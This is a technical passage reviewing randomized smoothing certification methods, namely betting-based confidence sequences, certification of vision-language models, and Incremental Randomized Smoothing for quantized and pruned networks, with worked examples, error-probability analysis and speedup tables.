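The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can shrink faster by more than a constant factor. The formula for the shares is undefined at the first sample, where k is 0, so the published algorithm shifts the index by one. In the experiments, Voráček tested more often, each time the sample had grown by 10%, and changed the schedule of shares to match.

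### Confidence sequences from betting

Another construction uses a hypothetical bettor who bets on whether f will return the guessed class on the next noisy copy. For each candidate value p of the probability that f returns this class, the bettor plays a separate game whose odds are fair if p is the true value. Money bet on the guessed class is multiplied by 1/p if f returns it, and money bet against it is multiplied by 1/(1 − p) if f doesn't. The bettor starts each game with 1 unit and bets everything each round, dividing it between the two outcomes according to how often f has returned the guessed class so far.

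If p is the true value, the bettor's expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the division. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.001, the program rules out a candidate p once the bettor in that game has turned 1 unit into 1,000. It can check after every sample because the inequality covers the whole game.

The stakes depend only on past results and not on p, so the program can compute the wealth in any game from one record of bets, without simulating infinitely many games. The remaining candidates always form an interval, and the program finds its ends by binary search. If the bettor staked everything on one outcome, a single surprise would end the game, so the program adds half an imaginary result to each side when it computes the share.

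If f always returns the top class, this method certifies r = 0.5 at σ = 1 after 25 samples. A test planned in advance needs 19, so being able to stop at any time requires six more samples. At practical sample sizes, the betting intervals are usually slightly narrower than those from the union bound, but in the long run they are wider because their width contains ln t in place of ln ln t.

The idea applies well beyond robustness certification. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls such methods the most technically novel development in its field over the past decade. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a betting test to stop sampling answers from a language model once one answer is reliably the most common.

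### How many samples each decision took

Voráček compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 with a WideResNet-40-2, a residual network with wide layers, then retrained the network and repeated the comparison. The table gives the average number of samples per decision.

| Network and radius | Betting | Union bound | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, r = 0.5 | 531 | 635 | 1,976 |
| Original, r = 1.25 | 2,169 | 2,557 | 3,593 |
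| Original, r = 2 | 2,130 | 2,670 | 4,623 |
| Retrained, r = 0.5 | 2,206 | 2,665 | 4,150 |
| Retrained, r = 1.25 | 1,665 | 1,674 | 2,266 |
| Retrained, r = 2 | 3,932 | 3,717 | 4,760 |

Both kinds of confidence sequence needed fewer samples than staged sampling in every row, but by varying amounts. For the original network, betting used 3.7 times fewer samples than staged sampling at r = 0.5 and 2.2 times fewer at r = 2. For the retrained network, it used only 1.2 times fewer at r = 2. Retraining alone quadrupled the betting method's average sample count at r = 0.5. A likely reason for this variation is that a few inputs near the threshold account for most of the samples, and the number of such inputs changes from one network to another.

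At r = 0.5, a decision for the original network took 0.05 seconds with betting and 0.13 seconds with stages. An input exactly at the threshold could keep a confidence sequence running indefinitely, so a practical program needs a maximum sample size. Abstaining at that maximum does not weaken the guarantee.

Confidence sequences can also estimate a radius to a chosen precision, as Chen and colleagues intended, but with a sound guarantee. The program stops sampling when the interval for p_A is narrow enough. Reaching a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 samples with either kind of sequence and 769,000 with the staged method. Reaching 0.03 took about 21,000 and 81,000, respectively.

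Park and colleagues point out that all of these methods still run the network on noisy images. Lin and colleagues replace most of the runs with their linear approximation and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices, but these speedups aren't comparable with those from methods that keep the sampling guarantee.

### Certifying with the runner-up class

All the methods so far use the short radius formula, which cannot certify an input whose top class gets less than half of the noisy copies. Voráček suggests using part of α for a lower bound on the top class and the rest for an upper bound on the most frequent other class. In one CIFAR-10 experiment at σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 without extra samples.

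*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* argues that a two-way split is not enough, because the data determine which classes the program compares. Its method groups the classes after a first round of samples. The top class and the runner-up each get their own group, and the remaining classes start in one merged group. While the merged group has more results than the runner-up, the program splits classes off from it. The program then draws fresh samples and divides α by the number of groups.

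The objection is right if the same samples both select the top class and provide its bound. If a separate first stage fixes the top class, as in CERTIFY, the two-way split appears valid. The true runner-up is then one particular class, and the probability that its upper bound is too low is at most the allowed value. The program uses the highest upper bound among the other classes, which can't be lower than the true runner-up's.

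### Vision-language models

Sample savings matter most for large generative models, which must write a whole answer for each noisy copy. Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and respond in text, so smoothing them requires a way to turn free text into classes. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adapted smoothing to these models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to generated answers by using a second model as a judge.

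The judge can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted actions, or group answers that mean the same thing. The procedure keeps the prompt fixed, adds noise to the image, and counts the labels. If most answers are harmless, the usual formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can make most answers harmful.

The judge sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it mislabels each answer with probability ε, whichever class the answer belongs to. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the judge reports a share of

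q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε,

so p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When q is above one half and ε is below it, p is at least as large as q, and the uncorrected radius is safe. With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, for example, p is 0.94.

This depends on the two kinds of error being equally likely, which is doubtful for a real judge. If the judge misses 20% of harmful answers but never mislabels harmless ones, it will label 60% of answers harmless when only 50% are. The formula then certifies a radius of 0.25σ where the correct value is zero. The certificate still holds for the judge's verdict, but not for whether the answers are harmful.

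Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, at σ = 0.5, with Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, as the judge. The prompts were harmful requests from an earlier study in which attackers altered an accompanying image to make a model comply. The average certified radius with 100 samples was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and half of the radius with 10,000. On four A100 graphics cards, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000. Because the cards processed samples in parallel, up to about 50 samples took no longer than the 1.6 seconds needed for a single answer.

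The published algorithm picks the majority label from the same samples it uses to compute the bound. CERTIFY avoids this problem by picking the label from separate samples in a first stage. With two labels, halving α in the published algorithm would also correct the problem. The certificate covers only changes to the image, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who rewrites the prompt. For content moderation, the smoothed system returns only a verdict, and the deployer still has to decide which answer to show the user.

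## Transferring a certificate by bounding how often two models disagree

Adaptive sampling reduces the computation needed to certify one model, but it has to start over when the model changes. Incremental Randomized Smoothing (IRS), an incremental certification method that Ugare and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, instead reuses the stored results for the original classifier f. If the updated classifier f′ rarely disagrees with f on the same noisy copies of an input, it must return the top class nearly as often as f does.

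### From disagreements to a radius

Let A be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of an input x, and let p_A be the probability that f returns A. Let ζ be the probability that f and f′ return different classes on the same noisy copy. If f′ does not return A on a copy, then either f does not return A on it or the two models disagree on it. By the union bound, the probability that f′ does not return A is at most (1 − p_A) + ζ, so f′ returns A with probability at least p_A − ζ.

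The radius theorem accepts any valid lower bound on the top-class probability. If p_A − ζ is above one half, the smoothed version of f′ therefore predicts A everywhere within the radius

R′ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ).

In practice, a lower confidence bound replaces p_A and an upper confidence bound replaces ζ.

The same argument limits the other classes. If f returns some class with probability at most p_B, f′ returns it with probability at most p_B + ζ, which gives the full formula

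R′ = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ζ)).

For an input with p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.1 and ζ = 0.004, this radius is 0.75σ, compared with 0.77σ for f. Ugare and colleagues prove that the short form never exceeds the full one. They use the short form in their algorithm, as Cohen and colleagues did in CERTIFY.

The proof doesn't depend on how f′ was derived from f, so the two models may even have different architectures, as long as they rarely disagree. The transfer also works in either direction. Ugare and colleagues note that stored results for an 8-bit model could be used to certify its 32-bit version.

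Their theorem assumes a limit on disagreement at every possible input, but the proof uses that limit only at x, the input being certified. There is no need to check how often the models disagree on noisy copies of a perturbed input x + δ, because the radius theorem turns a probability measured at x into a guarantee for the whole ball around it.

Given only p_A and ζ, the best lower bound on the probability that f′ returns A is p_A − ζ. f′ reaches this bound if the update changes the answer only on noisy copies that f assigns to A. Assuming this worst case means that a transferred radius can never exceed the radius stored for f, and that an input on which f abstained stays uncertified even if the update made the model more robust there.

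### Bounding the disagreement rate

After quantization or light pruning, ζ is usually near 0, and a proportion near 0 takes far fewer samples to bound than one near 1/2.

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, derives an approximation to the Clopper–Pearson bound that is easy to calculate by hand. If the models disagree on a share s of n copies, the upper bound on ζ is about

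s + z · √(s(1 − s)/n) + (z²(1 − 2s) + 2 − s)/(3n),

where z is 3.09 for an error probability of 0.001.

For 20 disagreements in 10,000 copies, the three terms are 0.0020, 0.0014 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.00376 before rounding. The exact bound is 0.00380. Without the last term, which many textbook formulas omit, the sum would be only 0.0034. A certificate must use the exact bound because underestimating ζ makes the radius too large.

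### The cache and the algorithm

IRS needs cached results from the certification of f. For each input, the cache holds the guessed top class, the lower confidence bound on its probability, a random seed for each noisy copy, and the class f returned on that copy. A seed is a number from which a random number generator can reproduce the noise.

To certify f′ with n′ noisy copies, the program proceeds as follows:

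1. Read the class A and the lower bound on p_A from the cache, and compare the bound with a threshold γ just below 1.
2. If the bound is below γ, regenerate the first n′ noisy copies from their seeds and run f′ on them.
3. Count the copies on which f′ and f return different classes, and compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on ζ with error probability α_ζ.
4. Subtract this bound from the stored bound on p_A. If the result is above one half, return A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.
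5. If the stored bound is γ or higher, skip steps 2 to 4. Run f′ on n′ copies with new noise, count how often it returns A, and compute the radius from the ordinary lower bound with error probability α + α_ζ.

Both routes run f′ exactly n′ times, so the choice of γ affects the radius but not the running time. The second route doesn't need a first stage to guess the top class, because the cache already contains a guess, A. If A is not the top class of f′, the program almost always abstains, as CERTIFY does after a wrong guess.

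The cache is small because it stores seeds instead of noise. The noise for 100,000 copies of one 224-by-224 colour image would take up about 60 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Ugare and colleagues report that the seeds took up less than 2 megabytes for their largest benchmark. They suggest that developers could ship the cache with a certified model so that others can compress the model and recertify the result. Anyone who does so must trust that the stored bounds are correct, since checking them would require running f again.

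The cache covers only inputs on which f has already been certified, such as a fixed test set. A new photograph that arrives after deployment has no stored results, and certifying f on it first would eliminate the saving in computation.

The algorithm also uses n′ runs on every input where f abstained, although the transfer cannot succeed there. A program could skip these inputs without losing any certificates, or sample f′ directly in case f′ can be certified there.

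### Why both estimates can use the same noise

Counting disagreements requires both models' answers on the same copies. With the stored seeds, the program can look up the answers of f and run only f′, whereas new noise would require running both models on every copy. This halves the work if the two models are equally fast, and Ugare and colleagues report the same factor of two.

The bounds on p_A and ζ are then not independent, since an unusual set of noise patterns can affect both, but the guarantee holds anyway. The bound on p_A is too high with probability at most α, and the bound on ζ is too low with probability at most α_ζ. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore at most α + α_ζ, however the two errors are related. The bound on f′ is correct whenever both are correct.

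This requires that f′ was chosen independently of the noise. If an engineer tried many versions of f′ and kept the one with the fewest disagreements on the stored copies, the count would be biased downwards.

Replaying seeds can also fail when the software or hardware changes. According to *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for the machine learning library PyTorch, results may differ between software releases, platforms, and CPUs and GPUs, even with identical seeds. Ugare and colleagues used PyTorch and ran their 8-bit models on a CPU and the others on a GPU. The safest way to replay the noise is to generate it on the same type of device with the same software version, then copy it to wherever the model runs.

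If the replay goes wrong, the program loses certificates but does not issue false ones. The union-bound argument works for any pairing of the copies, because it only requires each model to receive noise with the right distribution. Suppose there are two classes and each model returns A on 80% of its copies. If the noise patterns are unrelated, the models will appear to disagree 32% of the time. Subtracting this from 0.80 leaves 0.48, so the program abstains. A sudden rise in abstentions after a software upgrade may therefore come from the random number generator rather than the model.

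### A worked example

Suppose σ = 1 and f returned class A on 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. With α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 0.796, which gives f a certified radius of 0.828.

After quantization, the program replays 10,000 of these copies and finds 20 on which f′ returns a different class. With α_ζ = 0.001, ζ is at most 0.0038. The top-class probability of f′ is therefore at least 0.792, and its certified radius is 0.814.

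Suppose instead that the program does not use the cache and runs f′ on 10,000 new copies, of which 80% again fall in class A. Ugare and colleagues give this baseline an error probability of 0.002, the sum of the two error probabilities that IRS uses. The lower bound is then 0.788 and the radius is 0.800. Reaching a radius of 0.814 without the cache takes about 23,000 copies, so IRS needs less than half as many in this example.

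IRS does better because uncertainty lowers its bound less. Its bound is 0.0077 below the observed 80%, and about half of that gap comes from the original estimate of p_A and half from ζ. Direct sampling with 10,000 new copies gives a bound 0.0117 below the observed value.

Running f′ on more copies soon stops improving the IRS radius much. If the program replayed all 100,000 copies and found 200 disagreements, the bound on ζ would fall to 0.0025, but the radius would rise only to 0.819, compared with 0.829 from direct sampling with 100,000 copies. More copies tighten the bound on ζ, but IRS always subtracts at least the true disagreement rate, and the sampling error in the cached bound remains. IRS is therefore useful for getting most of the radius with few samples, but full certification is still preferable when there is time for it.

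### Why near-certain inputs need direct sampling

Now suppose f returned A on 99,900 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound on p_A is then 0.99865 and the radius is 3.00. The table compares this case with the earlier one for several numbers of disagreements in 10,000 replayed copies. The last row gives the result of running f′ on 10,000 new copies if f′ returns A as often as f did.

| Disagreements in 10,000 copies | Upper bound on ζ | Radius if f returned A on 80% | Radius if f returned A on 99.9% |
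|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.822 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 0.0038 | 0.814 | 2.57 |
| Direct sampling of f′ | – | 0.800 | 2.83 |

In the 80% case, IRS gives a larger radius than direct sampling for up to about 50 disagreements. In the 99.9% case, it does so only with at most one disagreement, and even then the gain is small.

Direct sampling catches up for two reasons. The probability it estimates is now also close to the edge of its range, so 10,000 copies are enough for a precise bound. Subtracting ζ now reduces the radius much more, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1.

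The method switches to direct sampling at a threshold γ, before this loss becomes too large. Ugare and colleagues chose γ by comparing the average certified radius of 8-bit models on a small set of validation images. Of the values they tried between 0.9 and 0.999, the best was 0.99 for CIFAR-10 networks and 0.995 for the ImageNet network. The exact choice made little difference. On ImageNet, the average radius ranged from 0.458 at γ = 0.9 to 0.467 at 0.995. This average should be more sensitive to γ than certified accuracy at a small radius, because it gives so much weight to inputs with p_A near 1.

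The share of inputs above the threshold depends on the noise level. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, it was 36% at σ = 0.25 but only 3% at σ = 1.0. At low noise, IRS therefore reuses only the stored class for more than a third of the inputs and does the rest of their certification from scratch.

### Counting only the switches away from the top class

IRS counts every disagreement, but many of them cannot lower the probability of class A. If f returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies, the exact share for f′ is

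p_A − P(f returns A and f′ does not) + P(f′ returns A and f does not).

Only copies that move from A to another class reduce the probability that f′ returns A. Copies that move from a wrong class to A raise it, and copies that move from one wrong class to another don't affect it. So the program can count only the copies on which f returns A and f′ does not, and subtract an upper bound on their probability. This refinement is not part of the published algorithm, but it follows from the same argument. It needs nothing new, because the cache already holds the prediction of f for every copy.

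In the worked example, suppose that 10 of the 20 disagreements are switches away from A. The upper bound falls from 0.0038 to 0.0024, and the radius rises from 0.814 to 0.819. Matching that radius by direct sampling would take about 34,000 copies instead of 23,000. If all 20 are switches away from A, the radius stays at 0.814, so the one-sided count never gives a smaller radius.

The gain should be largest when p_A is low and there are many classes. If f returns A on only 60% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, the other 40% may be spread over several similar breeds of dog. A small change in the weights can change which of those breeds f returns for a given copy, and ordinary IRS subtracts every such change from the probability of A.

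A program could also add a lower bound on how often copies switch towards A. This would let a transferred radius exceed the original one after an update that improves the model. But it requires a third confidence statement and gains almost nothing when such switches are rare. If 10 in 10,000 copies switch towards A, the lower bound is only 0.0003.

### The error probability of the whole procedure

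Ugare and colleagues state that a result of IRS is correct with probability at least 1 − (α + α_ζ), which is 99.8% with their settings. Their theorem proves this for the bound p_A − ζ. For inputs above the threshold γ, they rely on the standard guarantee for direct sampling, with the same total error probability. Each guarantee holds for a program that always uses the corresponding method. But IRS chooses the method by comparing the cached bound with γ, and because that bound is random, an input near the threshold may be handled by either method.

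A limit for the complete algorithm follows from considering two cases:

- If the true p_A is below γ, the program samples f′ directly only when the cached bound is at least γ and therefore too high. This has already been counted as an error in the cached bound. Every false certificate therefore involves either that error or one in the bound on ζ, and the total probability is at most α + α_ζ.
- If the true p_A is γ or higher, a cached bound below γ cannot be too high. On the disagreement route, only the bound on ζ can then be wrong, with probability at most α_ζ. On the direct route, the new bound is wrong with probability at most α + α_ζ. Together these come to α + 2α_ζ.

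The simple limit that covers both cases is therefore α + 2α_ζ. With both values at 0.001, it is 0.3% instead of the stated 0.2%. The real error rate would exceed 0.2% only if the bound on ζ failed mostly when the cached bound happened to be low. The shared noise makes this possible, but it may never happen with real models.

If the program drew new noise for the disagreement count, the stated limit would hold in full. The bound on ζ would then be equally likely to be wrong on either route, so the two routes' error probabilities would be averaged rather than added. But the program would have to run both f and f′ on every copy, so it would lose the saving from the stored predictions.

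A repair that reduces the radius less is to give the direct route an error probability of α instead of α + α_ζ. The error probabilities in the second case then also add up to α + α_ζ, and the first case is unaffected. In the example with 99.9% of copies in class A, this lowers the direct-sampling radius from 2.83 to 2.82.

The threshold γ could also be dropped, so that it doesn't need tuning. Replaying the stored copies through f′ shows both how often f′ disagrees with f and how often f′ returns A. The program could compute a radius from each count and return the larger one, provided that the error probabilities of all the bounds are added up. With α = 0.001 for the cached bound and 0.0005 for each of the two new ones, the total is 0.2%. The examples with 20 disagreements at 80% and 10 misses at 99.9% then give radii of about 0.814 and 2.80, close to what the better method gives in each case.

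### Choosing among several stored models

Selection causes a larger accounting problem when the cache covers many models and the program picks the closest one. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* applies IRS to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, such as "a picture of a ship". Rewording the descriptions changes the classifier, even though the network's weights stay the same. The method stores results for 70 wordings, or prompts, and uses them to certify a new one.

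Prompts with similar wording, even those with almost identical numerical representations, could have very different top-class probabilities on the same image. The method therefore runs the new prompt on 10,000 noisy copies of each image and picks the stored prompt whose predictions disagree least with the new one's. If the two disagree on more than 1% of the copies, the method runs the full certification instead of transferring the certificate. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of 500 ImageNet images had a stored prompt within that limit.

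The method then uses the same 10,000 copies to compute the upper bound on ζ, and assigns the certificate a confidence of 1 − α − α_ζ. The proof doesn't justify that confidence, because the lowest of 70 counts is likely to be low partly by chance, and the selected prompt's cached bound on p_A comes from some of the same noise. A union bound over all 70 prompts allows an error probability of up to 70(α + α_ζ), or 14% if both values are 0.001. The actual error probability is probably much lower, since a slightly low count isn't enough to make a certificate false.

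Dividing both error probabilities by 70 restores the stated limit for certificates that come from a stored prompt. With the worked example's numbers, this raises the bound on ζ from 0.0038 to 0.0046 and lowers the radius only from 0.814 to 0.807.

For CLIP, a different cache makes the transfer unnecessary. A new prompt changes only the text side of the comparison, so the network's representation of each noisy image stays the same. The program can store all 100,000 representations and compare them with the new prompt. This gives the same radius as full certification, because no disagreement has to be subtracted. It reduced the time per ImageNet image from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds. The same approach would work for any update that leaves the compute-intensive early part of a network unchanged. It requires hundreds of megabytes for each image and noise level, and it cannot help with quantization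 or pruning of the whole network, which changes the representations.

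## Measured speedups on quantized and pruned networks

Ugare and colleagues tested IRS on ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 with CIFAR-10, and on ResNet-50 with ImageNet. These are residual networks, and the number in each name is how many layers the network has. For each noise level, they used a copy of the network trained on images with that level of noise. The original classifier f was the 32-bit version, which they quantized to fp16, bf16 or int8. The first two are 16-bit floating-point formats (bf16 covers a wider range of values but keeps fewer digits), and int8 uses 8-bit integers. They also pruned f by removing the 5%, 10% or 20% of weights closest to zero.

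### Time to reach the same average radius

IRS and certification from scratch take about the same time for the same number of noisy copies, because both run the updated classifier f′ once per copy. IRS is faster only when it reaches the same average certified radius (ACR) with fewer copies.

To measure the speedup, Ugare and colleagues first certified f on 500 test images, using n copies of each. They then certified f′ with ten smaller budgets n′, once with IRS and once with CERTIFY, and plotted total time against ACR. To average the speedup over a curve, they divided the area under CERTIFY's curve by the area under IRS's, using only the range of ACR that both methods reached. This restriction usually understates the benefit of IRS, because IRS usually reached a higher ACR, but it favours IRS in the cases where CERTIFY's was higher.

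The reported times leave out the certification of f, on the grounds that it adds the same amount to both methods. That is reasonable if f needs a certificate anyway, but a user who wants one only for f′ could run CERTIFY on f′ and never certify f. Suppose IRS needs 10,000 copies per image and CERTIFY needs 41,000. Each update with IRS then saves 31,000 copies, so even if certifying f to fill the cache takes 100,000 copies, IRS uses fewer copies in total from the fourth update on. If IRS is only 1.33 times faster and CERTIFY needs 50,000 copies, it takes nine updates.

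### The headline result and the averages

The largest speedup in the paper's abstract, 4.1×, comes from the int8 version of ResNet-110 at σ = 1, with n = 100,000 and n′ between 5,000 and 50,000. CERTIFY took 2.91 hours to reach an ACR that IRS reached in 0.71 hours. IRS also reached an ACR above 0.565, which CERTIFY did not reach with any budget tested.

The same test on ImageNet gave much smaller gains. IRS reduced the time to reach an ACR of 0.875 from 27.82 to 22.45 hours (1.24×), and the time to reach an ACR of 0.90 from 53.93 to 40.58 hours (1.33×).

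These times are long because PyTorch did not support int8 networks on graphics cards, so Ugare and colleagues ran them on a 48-core CPU. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* reports 27 seconds per ImageNet image for standard smoothing on four V100 graphics cards, typically with 100,000 copies. At that rate, 500 images take less than four hours, and a 1.33× speedup would save less than an hour, compared with 13 hours on the CPU. The speedup ratio should depend little on the device, since it mostly reflects the number of copies.

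For the remaining experiments, Ugare and colleagues reduced n to 10,000 and n′ to between 100 and 1,000, because the larger values would have taken months. The table shows the average speedups.

| Network | σ | fp16 | bf16 | int8 | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
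| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 2.85 | 2.41 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
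| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.0 | 2.04 | 1.69 | 1.80 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

Speedups ranged from 1.14× to 3.02× for quantized networks and from 0.87× to 2.7× for pruned ones. The paper's text gives 0.99× as the lowest figure for pruning, but its table includes two values of 0.87× for ImageNet, where IRS took about 15% longer than starting from scratch. The int8 ResNet-110 at σ = 1 averages 2.6× here. The headline 4.1× figure for the same network is a single point on a curve measured with ten times as many copies of each image for f.

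### Why more noise helps

The speedup grows with σ in every column because stronger noise moves the top-class probability p_A away from 1, into the range where estimating it directly takes many samples. Suppose that, for a single image, the stored bound for f comes from 10,000 copies, and f′ agrees with f on all 1,000 replayed copies. The next table shows roughly how many new copies CERTIFY would need to prove the same radius at an error probability of 0.002, the value Ugare and colleagues used for CERTIFY.

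| Share of copies in the top class | Copies CERTIFY needs to match 1,000 with IRS |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4,200 |
| 80% | 3,700 |
| 95% | 2,400 |
| 99% | 1,300 |

At 99.9%, CERTIFY gives the larger radius even with the same 1,000 copies. The average speedup therefore depends on how many images fall into each range. For the ImageNet network, Ugare and colleagues found that fewer than 35% of the stored bounds above 0.5 were below 0.95 at σ = 0.25, compared with nearly 75% at σ = 1.

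IRS switches to direct sampling when the stored bound exceeds the threshold γ, so it provides almost no speedup on those images. On ImageNet, the bound exceeded γ for 29% of images at σ = 0.5, 14% at σ = 1 and 4% at σ = 2. The exact value of γ made little difference for int8 networks, but Ugare and colleagues used the same value for pruned networks without retuning it. IRS should switch at a lower γ for a network that disagrees with f more often, because the subtraction lowers the bound more.

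Average certified radius (ACR) may also understate the benefit of IRS, because it gives most weight to easy images, where IRS helps least. With 1,000 copies, CERTIFY abstains unless the top class gets about 55% of them, while IRS can certify an image whose top class gets only about 52% if the two models never disagree. Comparing certified accuracy at small radii might therefore favour IRS more, but Ugare and colleagues compared the two methods' speed only at equal ACR.

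### Disagreement and the floor on its bound

Pruning more weights reduces the speedup because f′ then disagrees with f more often. Ugare and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each image to compute an upper bound on ζ, the probability of disagreement, and averaged the bound over images. The average was between 0.006 and 0.01 for quantized networks. With 20% of the weights pruned, it was between 0.02 and 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.07 and 0.09 on ImageNet.

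A disagreement bound of 0.08 is too large for IRS to be useful. If 80% of an image's copies fall in the top class, CERTIFY needs only 1,000 new copies to prove that the class's probability is at most 0.04 below the observed share. IRS would subtract 0.08 for disagreement alone. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this problem. At σ = 1, pruning 20% of the weights reduced the smoothed ImageNet classifier's accuracy only from 48.8% to 47.8%.

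The small averages for quantized networks are less informative than they look. If f and f′ agree on all n′ copies, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is

1 − α_ζ^(1/n′),

where α_ζ is the error probability allowed for this bound. For 1,000 copies and α_ζ = 0.001, it equals 0.0069, and no result can give a lower value. Of the 27 averages reported for quantized networks, 15 are 0.006. Since that is below the floor, the table must either cut off digits instead of rounding or use a looser error probability. In both cases, these networks disagreed with the original on about one copy in 1,000 or fewer. The true rate could be one in 2,000 or one in a million, so these entries mainly reflect the number of copies and can't show which kind of quantization changes the network least.

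The higher averages reflect real disagreement but overstate it. A bound of 0.02 corresponds to about 7 or 8 disagreements in 1,000 copies, and a bound of 0.08 to about 54. The paper also gives two different averages for ImageNet at σ = 1 with 10% of the weights removed, 0.008 in the main text and 0.02 in the appendix.

The floor also limits the speedups in the main table. With the smallest budget, 100 copies, the floor is 0.067, so IRS subtracts at least that much from the stored bound even if the update changes nothing. Direct sampling with 100 copies has an even wider margin for most images, so IRS can still outperform it.

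### What happens with more samples

The floor shrinks in proportion to 1/n′, while the margin of direct sampling shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n′. Larger budgets should therefore favour IRS, but only if the two models almost never disagree. Ugare and colleagues tested larger budgets on ResNet-20, with these average speedups:

| Quantization | σ | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
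| fp16 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| bf16 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| int8 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| fp16 | 1.0 | 2.85 | 3.88 | 4.58 |
| bf16 | 1.0 | 2.41 | 2.40 | 1.25 |
| int8 | 1.0 | 2.65 | 4.31 | 5.85 |

At σ = 1, the int8 speedup more than doubled to 5.85×, the highest in the paper, while the bf16 speedup fell to 1.25×. The bf16 speedup probably fell because bf16 changes a small share of predictions, which 1,000 copies per image were too few to detect. At σ = 0.25, more samples reduced the speedup for all three formats, because many images have a p_A so close to 1 that even rare disagreements greatly reduce the certified radius.

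Int8 does better than bf16 here, which is surprising because 8-bit integers normally round weights more coarsely. The reason may be that Ugare and colleagues used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts linear layers and leaves convolutions at full precision. These networks consist almost entirely of convolutions, with a single linear layer at the end. If Ugare and colleagues kept the default, their int8 networks differ from the originals only in that last layer, and the int8 speedups, including the headline 4.1×, might not carry over to networks with 8-bit convolutions.

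IRS loses its speed advantage over CERTIFY when the new sample budget n′ is large enough. With ResNet-20 at σ = 1, IRS was still faster when n′ was 70% of n. At 75% and 80%, CERTIFY reached a higher average certified radius (ACR) than IRS could, because a transferred radius can never exceed the one stored for the original classifier f.

Part of this limit comes from the error probabilities. The stored bound uses 0.001 and CERTIFY uses 0.002, which lets CERTIFY match the stored radius with about 87% of the original copies. IRS would therefore lose its advantage at about 87% even if f and f′ never disagreed. The 70% figure comes from a noise level that suits IRS well, so the limit is probably lower at σ = 0.25.

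### IRS inside a search for compressed networks

*ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) later used IRS as intended, to certify many candidates during a search, in this case for networks in which each layer has its own number of bits. Three of the five researchers had also worked on IRS, so *ARQ* extends the same group's work and is not an independent test.

The search begins by certifying the full-precision network with 10,000 copies of each of 500 validation images. It then repeats these steps:

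1. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, chooses the number of bits for every layer's weights and for the values passed between layers.
2. The program quantizes the network accordingly and briefly fine-tunes it on noisy images.
3. IRS certifies the result with 500 copies per image.
4. The agent receives the change in ACR, compared with the original network, as its reward.

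On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, IRS gave a 1.32× speedup over running CERTIFY on every candidate, near the low end of the earlier results for quantized versions of this network. Low precision in every layer and fine-tuning both change more predictions than the quantization Ugare and colleagues tested. With 500 copies, ζ also cannot fall below about 0.014, twice the minimum with 1,000. If the 1.32× covers the whole search, including fine-tuning, certification alone sped up by more.

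The search did not find worse networks with IRS than with CERTIFY. At the three noise levels, the networks' ACRs were 0.418, 0.530 and 0.550 with IRS, and 0.414, 0.526 and 0.537 with CERTIFY. These differences are too small to show that IRS improves the search. Yang and colleagues certified the final networks from scratch with a million copies per image, so an error in IRS could have affected which networks the search found but not the validity of their final certificates.

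Rewarding ACR could encourage the agent to neglect hard images, as Sun and colleagues' training method did to expose the metric's flaws, but the network selected by ACR showed little sign of this. At σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy at radius zero was 67.2%, compared with 68.2% for the full-precision network and 67.0% for one selected by accuracy.

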